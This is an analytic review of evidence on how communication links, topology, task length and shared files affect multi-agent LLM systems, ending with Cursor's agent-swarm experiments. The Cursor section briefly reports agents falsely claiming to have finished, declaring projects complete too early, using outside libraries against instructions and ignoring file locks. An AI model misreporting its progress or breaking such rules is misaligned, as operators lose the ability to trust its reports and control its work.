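Results are also mixed for three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research. With the original models, the decentralized group scored 14 points higher than the independent group on average. The gap was 13 points for GPT-5.2, 10 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4 for Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that newer models lose somewhat less without links. But the decentralized group's lead over a single agent was 3 points for the original models and 3, 14 and 6 points, respectively, for the newer ones. By that comparison, the newer models gained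 at least as much from working together as the original ones.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that groups stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If this is right, better models should make links less valuable on any fixed set of tasks. The threshold comes from the two terms in their equation that contain the number of agents, $n$:

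$$0.040\,\log(1+n) - 0.236\,P\log(1+n)$$

Here $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $\log(1+n)$ is on a similar scale. Adding agents raises predicted success as long as $0.040 - 0.236P$ is positive, or when $P$ is below 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. That seems slightly too low, since the threshold is above the average and the average single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time.

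Statistical uncertainty is a more serious problem. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, that interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The evidence for the second coefficient also weakens under stricter tests. Its p-value rises from 0.004 in the basic analysis to 0.105 when the analysis allows for similarities between configurations from the same benchmark, and to 0.084 after a correction for testing 19 coefficients. Most of the other coefficients also fail at least one of these checks. The separate coefficient for single-agent success passes both, which is why Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust result. But that coefficient is positive, and shows only that groups tend to do well on tasks where single agents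 also do well.

As further support, they cite the two software benchmarks, where the rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. However, some of this agreement would occur by chance. Suppose an agent and a group would both solve half of all tasks in the long run. In a sample of 20 tasks, the agent might solve eight or twelve. The group will then seem to help when the agent was unlucky and to hurt when it was lucky.

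Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, worked out the size of this effect. Let $\beta$ be the true slope of the group's gain against the agent's ability, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. With enough data, the measured slope approaches

$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

If $\beta$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the slope will appear to be −0.2. In their simulations of the 16-case check, the rule predicted the right direction 74% of the time on average if the effect was real and 60% if it was not. A score of 15 out of 16 occurred in 4% of simulations with a real effect and 1% of those without, so it supports the rule, but not strongly.

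Yang and Shi then tested the rule in a preregistered study of about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Either one agent handled the whole conversation, or an orchestrator spoke to the customer while a second agent used the database and a third checked company policy. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 usable pairings of model and service type, and tied in the other. The rule predicted that the group would win in the two pairings where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the group lost by 13 and 22 points. The study did not resolve how the group's gain varies with capability, since the estimated slope was −0.41 with a confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68.

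Their group had an unusual handicap. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist. The second agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the second agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written. They did not repeat the full experiment with the definitions visible, so we don't know how much of the group's loss came from this restriction.

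Even a reliable threshold would not settle premise 3, because it would describe how hard a task is for a particular model, and operators tend to give better models harder tasks. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on today's bug reports may succeed only 20% of the time on the harder ones it gets later, which would put it back below the threshold.

### How well the equation predicts

The full equation explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so Kim and colleagues' measures of how the agents coordinate add very little.

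The equation looks better at choosing between architectures. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model using capability alone. But these configurations came from benchmarks that were also used to fit the equation. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted absolute success poorly. It is a little surprising that they reported the same 87% in January 2026, when the study had 180 configurations and did not yet include the two software benchmarks.

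The three newer models are a harder test of the equation. For each one, it predicted that the hybrid group would do best, with 56% success. The hybrid groups scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and another architecture beat them every time. Since the equation was wrong about a few agents using slightly stronger models, it is a poor guide to hundreds of agents using much stronger ones.

Kim and colleagues also varied group size for two Google models, using up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralized groups and gained less and less beyond five agents in centralized ones. This fits the argument that stronger agents need less help, at least on a task that doesn't grow with the group.

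### The turn-count law at 300 agents

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the total number of turns, $T$, that a group of $n$ agents takes, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

They use it to argue that communication uses up a fixed budget once a group has more than three or four agents. The table shows the formula's results for larger groups and how many tokens each turn could use if the whole group still had 4,800.

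| Agents | Total turns | Turns per agent | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 200 |
| 10 | 157 | 16 | 31 |
| 300 | 51,000 | 170 | 0.09 |

The figure for ten agents is just outside the range that Kim and colleagues tested, and a group might behave that way if its members all kept talking. Nobody would build the system that the figure for 300 agents describes, because a budget of 4,800 tokens would allow one token for every 11 turns. An operator with 300 agents would give them a far larger budget and a job large enough to justify it.

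The operator would also change how the agents communicate. Three hundred agents form 44,850 pairs, so 51,000 turns is slightly more than one per pair. The formula in effect assumes that everyone keeps talking to everyone. The agents could instead work in 30 teams of ten. The 30 team leads would meet in three groups of ten, and three leads, one from each group, would also meet. Applying the same formula to each team and each meeting gives about 5,200 turns, roughly a tenth as many. This estimate leaves out any extra turns needed to pass work between teams, and it doesn't cover the quality of the work. But it shows that the high turn count comes from the assumed topology, and that restricting links is the obvious way to reduce it.

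The formula also rests on too little data for such a long extrapolation. Kim and colleagues fitted it to averages for their architectures, which had between one and four agents. With three agents, the decentralized group took 26.1 turns, more than twice the independent group's 11.4. The formula therefore mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of changing how they communicate.

Later work suggests that the limit Kim and colleagues saw comes from how much agents have to read. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents published their findings to a shared datastore, and results kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the poor returns in earlier studies to designs in which the amount each agent reads grows without bound.

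### Comparisons across model generations

If stronger models benefit less from communication, groups should fall further behind single agents as models improve. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited published comparisons in which the baseline used several independent samples or matched the group's budget, and found the largest gap with the smallest models. Groups scored 9.0 points lower on average with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, 3.2 points lower with larger open models, and 3.4 points lower with proprietary ones. The benchmarks differed across the three sets of models, so the trend may partly reflect the tasks.

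A few studies from 2026 compare the effects of communication between particular models, and they disagree on the direction:

- *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) found a gain from communication on seven of nine benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B and on six of the same nine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The criterion was generous, since the best of several topologies had to beat a direct answer by only slightly more than two questions.
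- In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), messages lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model on a test of tool use but raised that of OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, they helped throughout.
- *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups of three propose research ideas under three topologies. The choice of topology explained 54% of the variation in how diverse the ideas were with DeepSeek-V3 and 83% with GPT-5.1. Diversity isn't the same as quality, but here the topology mattered more for the newer model.

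A model that reasons better can also be worse at sharing what it knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for each question among five agents. Llama 3.1 8B got 92.5% right when one agent had all the evidence, and 18.2% when a group had to pool it. In a smaller test of 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at length before it answers, got 100% with all the evidence and 0% when the evidence was divided. Its reasoning, which the other agents could not read, made up 94% of its text.

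Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of premise 3 in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*. They measured how many neighbors an agent needs, using groups of 40 agents and four models. The agents searched for a hidden combination of settings. In each round, an agent tested a partial guess, learned whether it was consistent with the answer, and heard about its neighbors' tests. Each surviving guess then split into two longer ones.

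The search succeeds only if agents eliminate wrong guesses faster than new ones appear. Let each wrong guess split into $b$ new ones per round, and let each neighbor's report eliminate a given wrong guess with probability $q$. With $d$ neighbors, the number of wrong guesses shrinks if

$$b(1-q)^d < 1$$

If $b$ is 2 and $q$ is 10%, an agent needs seven neighbors. In the actual tasks, $q$ rises over time because longer guesses contain more that a report can rule out.

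Zheng and colleagues estimated this critical number of neighbors for solving a simple puzzle, finding a fault in aircraft software, and identifying the forces in a physical system. In one condition, software automatically sent every test result to an agent's neighbors, and in another, the agents chose what to report and to whom.

| Model | Puzzle, automatic | Puzzle, free choice | Aircraft, automatic | Aircraft, free choice | Physics, automatic | Physics, free choice |
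|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | – | 10.9 | – | 6.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

When reports were automatic, the models needed similar numbers of neighbors, and none clearly needed fewer than the theory predicts. When agents could choose what to report, they often left out failed tests, which their neighbors needed to rule out wrong guesses. The GPT models needed far fewer neighbors than the Qwen models in this setting, mainly because they reported more of their results. An operator could therefore get much of the same benefit from a weaker model by automating the reports.

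Even the best of these groups needed six or more neighbors per agent. The ring that worked well in six-agent debates gives each agent only two, which would be far too few here for every model. The critical number marks where wrong guesses start to die out, but it doesn't measure how much success a group would lose just below it. Zheng and colleagues also chose tasks in which one agent's result is especially useful to the others. When a failed guess gives no information about the remaining options, as in guessing a password, their theory implies that no minimum number of links is needed.

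They also varied how much GPT-6 Luna reasoned before acting. More reasoning left the critical number about the same or raised it. When they reasoned more, the agents tended to work out the same best test and all run it, so the average number of different settings they tried on the aircraft task fell from 25.5 to 11.3. This counts against the idea that strong agents can coordinate by predicting each other, since these agents reasoned alike but did not use that to divide the work. Each agent was at least as likely to finish the search itself when it reasoned more, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

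## How longer tasks change the need to communicate

Premise 4 is that removing links still does little harm when a task lasts days or weeks instead of a few rounds. Whether this holds depends on what makes the task long, because some long tasks give agents more to tell each other, while others mainly give their messages more time to arrive.

### Steps, time and binding decisions

A task can be long because it has many steps, because it takes a lot of time, or because it contains many binding decisions, which later work has to follow unless someone redoes it. These often go together, but not always. Translating 10,000 unrelated product labels takes many steps, few of which restrict the others. Growing a cell culture for a week and then measuring it takes a long time but few steps. Designing a database may take only an hour, but every program that uses it has to follow the design.

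Binding decisions create most of the need for communication, since an agent that doesn't know about one may contradict it. Extra steps mainly test an agent's memory. Extra time can help, because messages have longer to arrive, or hurt, because facts have longer to change. The heavy losses that Kim and colleagues found on crafting tasks came from steps that depended on each other, which short tasks can also have.

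### Horizon in the theory of decentralized decisions

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard computer science model of agents that share a goal but each see only part of the situation. At every step, each agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Together, the actions change the state of the world and earn the group a reward. The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps. An agent's policy gives an action for every sequence of observations it might have received, and solving the problem means finding the policies that earn the most reward on average.

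Most of the theory dates from the early 2000s. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that decentralized control with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No method can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and the best methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If every agent sees the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

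Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, explain how the horizon enters. If an agent can make $|\Omega|$ different observations at each step and choose among $|A|$ actions, it has about $|\Omega|^T$ possible histories and therefore about

$$|A|^{|\Omega|^T}$$

possible policies. With two observations and two actions, that is 256 policies for three steps, 4.3 billion for five, and a number with 309 digits for ten.

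These results don't show that long tasks need more communication. They measure how hard it is to compute the best plan, not how much reward the agents lose by following that plan in silence. A problem can be extremely hard to solve exactly even when a simple routine without communication earns nearly the maximum reward. The proofs also describe the worst case, for horizons shorter than the number of states. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the problem can be much easier when the horizon is far shorter than that.

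Their results on structure are more useful here. If no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or what it observes, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state, then each agent needs only its current local state and the time. The size of its policy therefore grows in proportion to $T$ instead of exponentially. This holds even if the agents share a reward that depends on what all of them do. A long horizon therefore adds much less difficulty when the agents' work is separate in this way.

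Communication can also shorten the horizon that matters. In the same separate case, once agents exchange their observations, each needs to remember only the state at the time of the exchange, its own current state, and the current time. For agents that synchronize every hour, a month-long project is in this respect a series of one-hour tasks. But the result assumes that each exchange reveals the full state, and 300 agents could hardly read all of that every hour.

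### When a message is worth sending

Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, treated communication as paying a price to learn another agent's local state. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, define the value of communicating as the expected gain minus that price:

$$\text{VoC} = \mathbb{E}[V^*] - C - \mathbb{E}[V]$$

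Here $V^*$ is the reward if the agents share what they know and replan, $V$ is the reward if they continue in silence, and $C$ is the penalty for communicating.

In one of their examples, agent 1 is equally likely to collect a sample of type A or type B, while agent 2 is on its way to collect an A. The group earns 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. If agent 1 finds a B, telling agent 2 to switch is worth $10 - C$. If agent 2 asks instead, asking is worth only $5 - C$, because half the time agent 1 has an A and agent 2 doesn't need to switch. So agent 1 should tell agent 2 when it finds a B, and agent 2 can take silence to mean A. But if an operator removes the link between them, agent 2 can no longer infer anything from silence.

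A longer task also gives agents more chances to choose a good time to communicate. In another of these examples, waiting one step halved the expected number of messages without reducing the reward. Agents that considered only the present moment sent too many messages. The simulations had two agents and six or eight steps. Becker and colleagues varied how far ahead the agents looked but not how long the task lasted, so they did not measure whether messages become more valuable on longer tasks.

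As a rough estimate, if a fact saves an agent $g$ units of work per hour and stays true to the end, a message telling the agent that fact $t$ hours into a task of $H$ hours is worth $g(H - t) - C$, where $C$ is the work the message takes. Before subtracting $C$, learning the database format at the start of a 30-day project is worth 30 times as much as learning it a day before the end. The message is worth more in a longer project, but the agent still needs it only once.

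### A model of conflicting decisions

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. $N$ agents each make $r$ binding decisions an hour, and news of a decision takes $d$ hours to reach the other agents. If an agent makes a decision before hearing of another agent's earlier one, the two decisions conflict with probability $q$.

Take one decision by agent A. Agent B makes about $rd$ decisions in the $d$ hours before it and another $rd$ in the $d$ hours after it, so about $2rd$ of B's decisions could conflict with it. Over $H$ hours A makes $rH$ decisions, and the group contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of agents. The expected number of conflicts is therefore about

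$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \cdot rH \cdot 2rd \cdot q = N(N-1)\,q\,r^2 d H$$

The table uses $r = 2$, $d = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$.

| Agents | Hours | Others affected by each agent's decisions | Conflicts | Conflicts per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 100 | 299 | 179,000 | 6 |
| 300 | 100 | 5 | 3,000 | 0.1 |

The extra hours multiply the number of conflicts by 100, but only because the group makes 100 times as many decisions. The rate per agent-hour rises sixtyfold in the second row because each agent's decisions affect 299 others. If each agent's decisions affect only five others, as in the last row, the rate is the same as in the small group.

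Longer tasks do more damage when agents can't keep up with repairs. Suppose each conflict takes one new binding decision to repair. The 300 agents make 60,000 decisions in 100 hours, so with 3,000 conflicts they spend about one decision in 20 on repairs. With 179,000 conflicts, each decision creates about three conflicts that need repair, so the group falls further behind the longer it works.

Length also matters more if news never arrives. Any two decisions by different agents can then conflict, however far apart in time, and the expected number of conflicts becomes

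$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,q\,r^2 H^2$$

Six agents working in silence for 100 hours would have 6,000 conflicts, compared with 60 if news takes half an hour to arrive. Over a single hour, silence raises the number only from 0.45 to 0.6. (The approximate formula gives 0.6 for both one-hour cases because it ignores the start and end of the run.) A short test could therefore make silence look almost harmless even though it would cause thousands of conflicts in a long project.

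The model probably overestimates conflicts late in a project, because agents settle many conventions early and later decisions that follow them are less likely to clash.

### Delay and the pace of work

In the model, the number of decisions an agent makes before news arrives, $rd$, matters more than the delay itself. A half-hour delay hardly affects programmers who submit two changes a day, but an agent might submit dozens of changes in that half hour.

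Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared parallel coding agents that had no coordination, agents that were warned when a teammate changed a relevant file, and agents that started from a plan dividing the files among them and setting the order of merging. The combined code merged cleanly and passed its checks in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the plan. Warnings worked as well as the plan when agents worked one after another, but they were useless when agents worked at the same time, because they came after the conflicting edit.

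Muku also had between 2 and 32 simulated agents rewrite the same file at once. $n$ agents produced $n - 1$ conflicts with or without warnings, but none when they used the plan. Without the plan, conflicts grew linearly rather than with the square of $n$, presumably because each agent made one edit and every edit after the first failed to merge.

In a test with real agents, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the field. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in all 15 runs where the agents had the plan and in none of the 15 where they had warnings. But the plan described the exact change, while the warning mentioned only that a teammate might be editing something, so the plan's greater detail may explain the result as much as its earlier timing.

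The plan is an example of reorganizing work so that agents need fewer messages while they work. But Muku gave the planner an accurate list of the files each job would touch. In open-ended work, agents often find out which files they need only after they start.

Another way to shorten the delay is to have agents claim tasks in a shared log, where others can see a claim before duplicating the work. When coding agents did this in *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026), the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled.

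Real conflict rates give some idea of whether $q = 0.01$ is reasonable. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on pairs of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that AI agents had open at the same time. The changes conflicted in 119 of 601 pairs from the same coding agent and in 48 of 115 pairs from different ones. The sample was not representative, so these rates may not hold for other projects. If each pull request contained five binding decisions, there would be 25 pairs of decisions that could conflict between two pull requests. A $q$ of 1% would then give a 22% chance of at least one conflict, close to the 20% rate for pairs from the same agent.

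Delay can also change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) found that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell as the delay grew, then recovered at very long delays. Agents in that game can gain by exploiting each other, so the pattern may not apply to agents working on one product.

### Facts that stay true and facts that change

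There is a good argument that long tasks make the delays in sparse networks less harmful. If a fact never changes and takes $d$ hours to reach an agent, the agent lacks it for $d/H$ of a task that lasts $H$ hours. In a ring of 300 agents, if news takes half an hour to cross each link, the farthest agent hears it after 75 hours. That is three-quarters of a 100-hour project but only 2.5% of a 3,000-hour one.

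If the fact changes every $c$ hours, the agent has an outdated version for a share of the time equal to

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{c}\right)$$

The length of the task no longer appears in the formula. With a one-hour delay, an agent is out of date 0.6% of the time on a decision that changes weekly and half the time on one that changes every two hours. The farthest agent in the ring would never have the current version of anything that changed more often than once every 75 hours.

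Debates test only the favorable case, because the question and its answer stay the same throughout. A software project has both stable and changing facts. The program's purpose and main file formats may stay the same for months, while the list of failing tests changes constantly. An operator could safely send the stable facts by a slow route or write them down once. In another of Muku's experiments, agents with no record of a past decision repeated an earlier mistake every time, while agents with a record never did.

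Plans also go out of date when conditions change. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for coordinating two cooks in the video game Overcooked. Under changing conditions, success fell from 88% to 65% for ProAgent and from 91% to 72% for DPT-Agent, both existing methods, but only from 96% to 93% for SyncPlan. In SyncPlan, one coordinator writes a sequence of actions for each cook, including when to wait for the other, and a small detector triggers a new plan when events invalidate the old one.

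Without its extra training, SyncPlan fell from 92% to 88%, so most of its resilience probably comes from the procedure. The changing version was not harder for every method, since a simple greedy program improved from 41% to 59%. You et al. did not remove any links, so their results show how much outdated plans can hurt but not how much of that harm a sparser network would cause.

### Long games with and without messages

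The clearest evidence that length alone doesn't create a need for messages comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026), which tested teams of three agents in a survival game that can last 10,000 steps. Some goals required cooperation, such as mining the same block together. Others were ordinary goals, such as making tools. Agents could normally message the whole team. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that teams earned on the hardest setting.

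| Model | Cooperative goals, messages | Cooperative goals, no messages | Other goals, messages | Other goals, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

Removing messages cut the teams' reward on cooperative goals by more than half but had little effect on their reward for other goals. The teams pursued both kinds of goals in the same game, so the number of steps can't explain this difference.

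The time between dependent actions also mattered. Agents did better at handovers, where one starts a job and another finishes it within a short period, than at tasks where they had to act in the same step. On the hardest simultaneous tasks, even Gemini earned only 18% of the available reward. Handovers might therefore still work if messages took a slower route between agents, but Tessera and colleagues tested only full communication and none, so their results don't show how slow that route could be.

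In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found a large benefit from messages. They gave groups of 3 to 20 agents tasks with limits of 25 to 55 rounds in an online role-playing game. No agent had all the skills or materials it needed. In one task, miners had to supply ore and coal to a smelter, who made iron bars for the smiths.

Groups of Gemini 3 Flash agents succeeded on 52% of the 100 main tasks when they could chat. Without chat, they succeeded on 22.9%, apparently of a subset of 35 tasks on which groups with chat scored 54.3%, so the loss is probably about 31 points. Letting one agent see all the messages and coordinate the group raised success to 60%.

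A plan did not make up for the missing messages. Agents that received a plan written by people but could not communicate succeeded on 17.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than silent agents without a plan. The difference is only about two tasks, but the plan clearly didn't help much. Muku's plan worked because the division of files remained valid while the agents worked. In the game, however, one agent's failure could leave others waiting for materials that never arrived, and nobody could tell them to do something else.

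Even with messages, agents did not always keep up with events. Of the communication errors that Shu and colleagues identified, 38% were outdated or redundant messages, such as a question about materials for a staff that an agent had already made.

In the same study, success fell from 54.3% to 37.1% when the number of rounds was cut from 50 to 10. The tasks stayed the same and the agents had less time to finish them, so this result doesn't show whether messages matter more or less on shorter tasks.

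In a game with a time limit, communication can do more harm than good. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked without messages, agents with a leader, and agents that spoke in a fixed order before acting (a chain). The game stopped after a fixed amount of real time, so agents that spent longer talking had less time to play. The table gives average scores over five runs.

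| Team | No messages | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 3 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

Silent teams did best in four of the six cases, and teams with a leader in the other two. The scores varied a lot between runs. For three silent GPT-5.4 agents, the standard deviation was half the average.

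Six GPT-5.4 agents completed 68 steps on average when silent and 21 in the chain, where everyone had to wait for the discussion to finish. The chained agents also scored less per step, but agents reach the most valuable resources late in the game, so completing fewer steps itself lowers the score per step. With a longer time limit, an early discussion would take up a smaller share of the game and might be worth the time. Yang and colleagues did not vary the limit.

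### Length and topology together

None of these experiments varies task length and topology independently. *COOP²* compares three communication structures under one time limit. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* compares more topologies but gives networks with longer routes more rounds, so the number of rounds changes with the topology. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) varies whether coding agents work in turn or in parallel, what they can see, and whether they can exchange messages, but not how long the work lasts. All the games are also far smaller than the week-long coding runs some companies have reported.

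The conflict model at least suggests what such an experiment might find. Suppose again that 300 agents each make two binding decisions an hour, any two agents' decisions may conflict, and news takes half an hour to cross each link. The table gives the expected number of conflicts, this time allowing for the start and end of the run.

| Topology | 1 hour | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full connection | 1,350 | 179,000 |
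| Star | 1,790 | 356,000 |
| Ring | 1,790 | 10,100,000 |

After one hour, the star and the ring each have only a third more conflicts than full connection. Hardly any news has travelled more than one link, so the length of the routes makes no difference yet. After 100 hours, the star has twice as many conflicts as full connection and the ring has 57 times as many. An experiment shorter than the time news takes to cross the network can't measure the harm from long routes.

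Full connection would work less well in practice than these figures suggest, because each agent would have to read about 600 reports an hour. If each agent's decisions affect only five others, it has to read only ten reports an hour. When each agent is linked directly to those five, the group has about 3,000 conflicts in 100 hours, even with more than 98% of the links removed. But if the agents are connected in a ring and the five are scattered around it at random, news takes an average of about 38 hours to reach them. Conflicts then rise to 169,000, almost as many as when every agent is linked to every other and everyone's decisions affect everyone else.

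## Shared files and hierarchy in agent organizations of hundreds

Premise 5 is that large organizations coordinate through the kind of link that experimenters removed from small debates. Several developers have described projects in which many agents worked for days and most never messaged each other. The agents still affected each other's work because they edited the same files, ran the same tests and took jobs from the same lists.

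### Messages and shared state

A message reaches only the agents its sender chooses, whereas agents choose for themselves which shared files to open. Suppose an agent renames a function that twenty other agents' code depends on. To message all twenty, it would have to know who they are. If it only saves the change to the shared repository, each of the twenty will find out when its build fails with an error naming the missing function.

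We can write this as a second graph alongside the one for messages. Let $W_{ik} = 1$ if agent $i$ may write to file $k$, and $R_{jk} = 1$ if agent $j$ may read it. Agent $j$ can learn something from agent $i$ through shared state if

$$\sum_k W_{ik} R_{jk} > 0$$

If 300 agents can all read and write to one repository, 600 permissions connect all 44,850 pairs of agents. The repository has no context window to fill, unlike the orchestrator at the center of a star. Agents still have to find and read the right file, so these permissions set only an upper limit on how much they communicate.

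If an operator forbids these 300 agents to message each other, the message graph has no links, but all 44,850 pairs stay connected through the repository. Success under this rule is weak evidence of how a project would go if the operator also blocked access to the shared files.

### Equal agents with one shared file

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published three accounts of its experiments with large groups of agents between January and July 2026. The main project was a web browser written from scratch. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that a single agent lost track of the work and kept saying it had finished. Lin then had an agent divide the project into a graph of tasks and manually started other agents on those tasks. These agents could not communicate with each other or comment on the project as a whole. They worked faster, but the results were not much better.

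Next, Lin gave a group of agents equal roles and a shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Before editing the file, an agent had to take a lock, which was meant to keep the others from editing until it was released. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others edited the file without taking it.

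One lock can do this because only one agent can hold it at a time. If a task takes an agent an hour, and the agent holds the lock for a share $f$ of that hour, the group can finish at most $1/f$ tasks an hour, however many agents it has. A throughput of two or three agents would mean that each task held the lock for between a third and a half of the hour.

Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic updates. Agents could read the file freely, but an edit failed if someone else had changed the file since the agent last read it. The new scheme was simpler and more robust, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the group went long periods without progress. Every agent could see what all the others were doing, so a lack of communication links can't explain the failure. No one was responsible for the hard parts, which in Kim and colleagues' terms is a failure of coordination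 rather than communication.

### Planners and workers

Lin's next design separated the roles. A planner set out the work, an executor took responsibility for it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the problems, but each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the plan couldn't change until the cycle ended.

Lin tried merging the planner into the executor and dropping the judge. The executor now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code and merge it. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete too early.

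The design that lasted is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same with its own part. Each worker carries out one task on its own copy of the repository. The only message a worker sends is a single report to the planner that set the task, covering the work done, concerns, and unexpected findings.

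A tree of 300 agents has 299 links, the same number as a star. If each planner has ten agents under it, the tree has three levels below the root, and no message needs to cross more than six links. The message graph is therefore very sparse but has short routes, the combination that did well in the larger topology experiments.

The files stayed open to everyone. Hundreds of workers ran at once and sent their changes to the same branch, the line of versions that they all built on. Lin at first put an integrator in charge of quality and conflicts, but it became a bottleneck, like the final actor in a funnel. The workers proved able to resolve conflicts themselves.

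Lin also stopped requiring the whole program to be free of errors before every commit (a saved set of changes). Under that rule, many agents tried to fix the same small mistake and overwrote each other's repairs. Without it, errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. Lin suggests having an agent fix the errors in a copy of the program before release.

### What the browser run produced

The agents worked on the browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. At their fastest, they made about 1,000 commits an hour, and nobody had to intervene after the run started.

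Those figures measure activity, and the quality of the browser is harder to judge. Lin admits that the architecture of an early version could not grow into a full browser, and that the agents used some outside libraries although they had been told to start from scratch. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) cites a critic who accused the project of leaving most of the hard work to such libraries. By July, Lin described the browser as a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

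We also can't credit the hierarchy with all of the improvement over equal agents, because Lin rewrote the agents' prompts throughout and concluded that the prompts mattered more than the models or the software that ran them.

### Rebuilding a database with two versions of the system

Cursor's last account, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Lin had an old and a new version of the system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Both versions used the same models and had the same amount of time, and Lin graded them on a large set of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

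After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. All runs of the new version later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one needed 9,908.

The old version's agents also shared a repository, but being able to read each other's work did not ensure that they read it. In the run with Grok 4.5, planners who were unaware of each other built the same component more than once, and the program ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language. One file had 7,771 merge conflicts from 1,173 agents.

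Several of Lin's changes improved what the agents shared:

- Planners now recorded design decisions in shared documents. Code that relied on a decision had to refer to its document, and the compiler checked the reference.
- Agents kept a short guide for their successors, and the system put its index into every new agent's context.
- An agent that changed a central part of the program left a comment with its reasons. Other agents' code then failed to build, and the errors led them to the comment.

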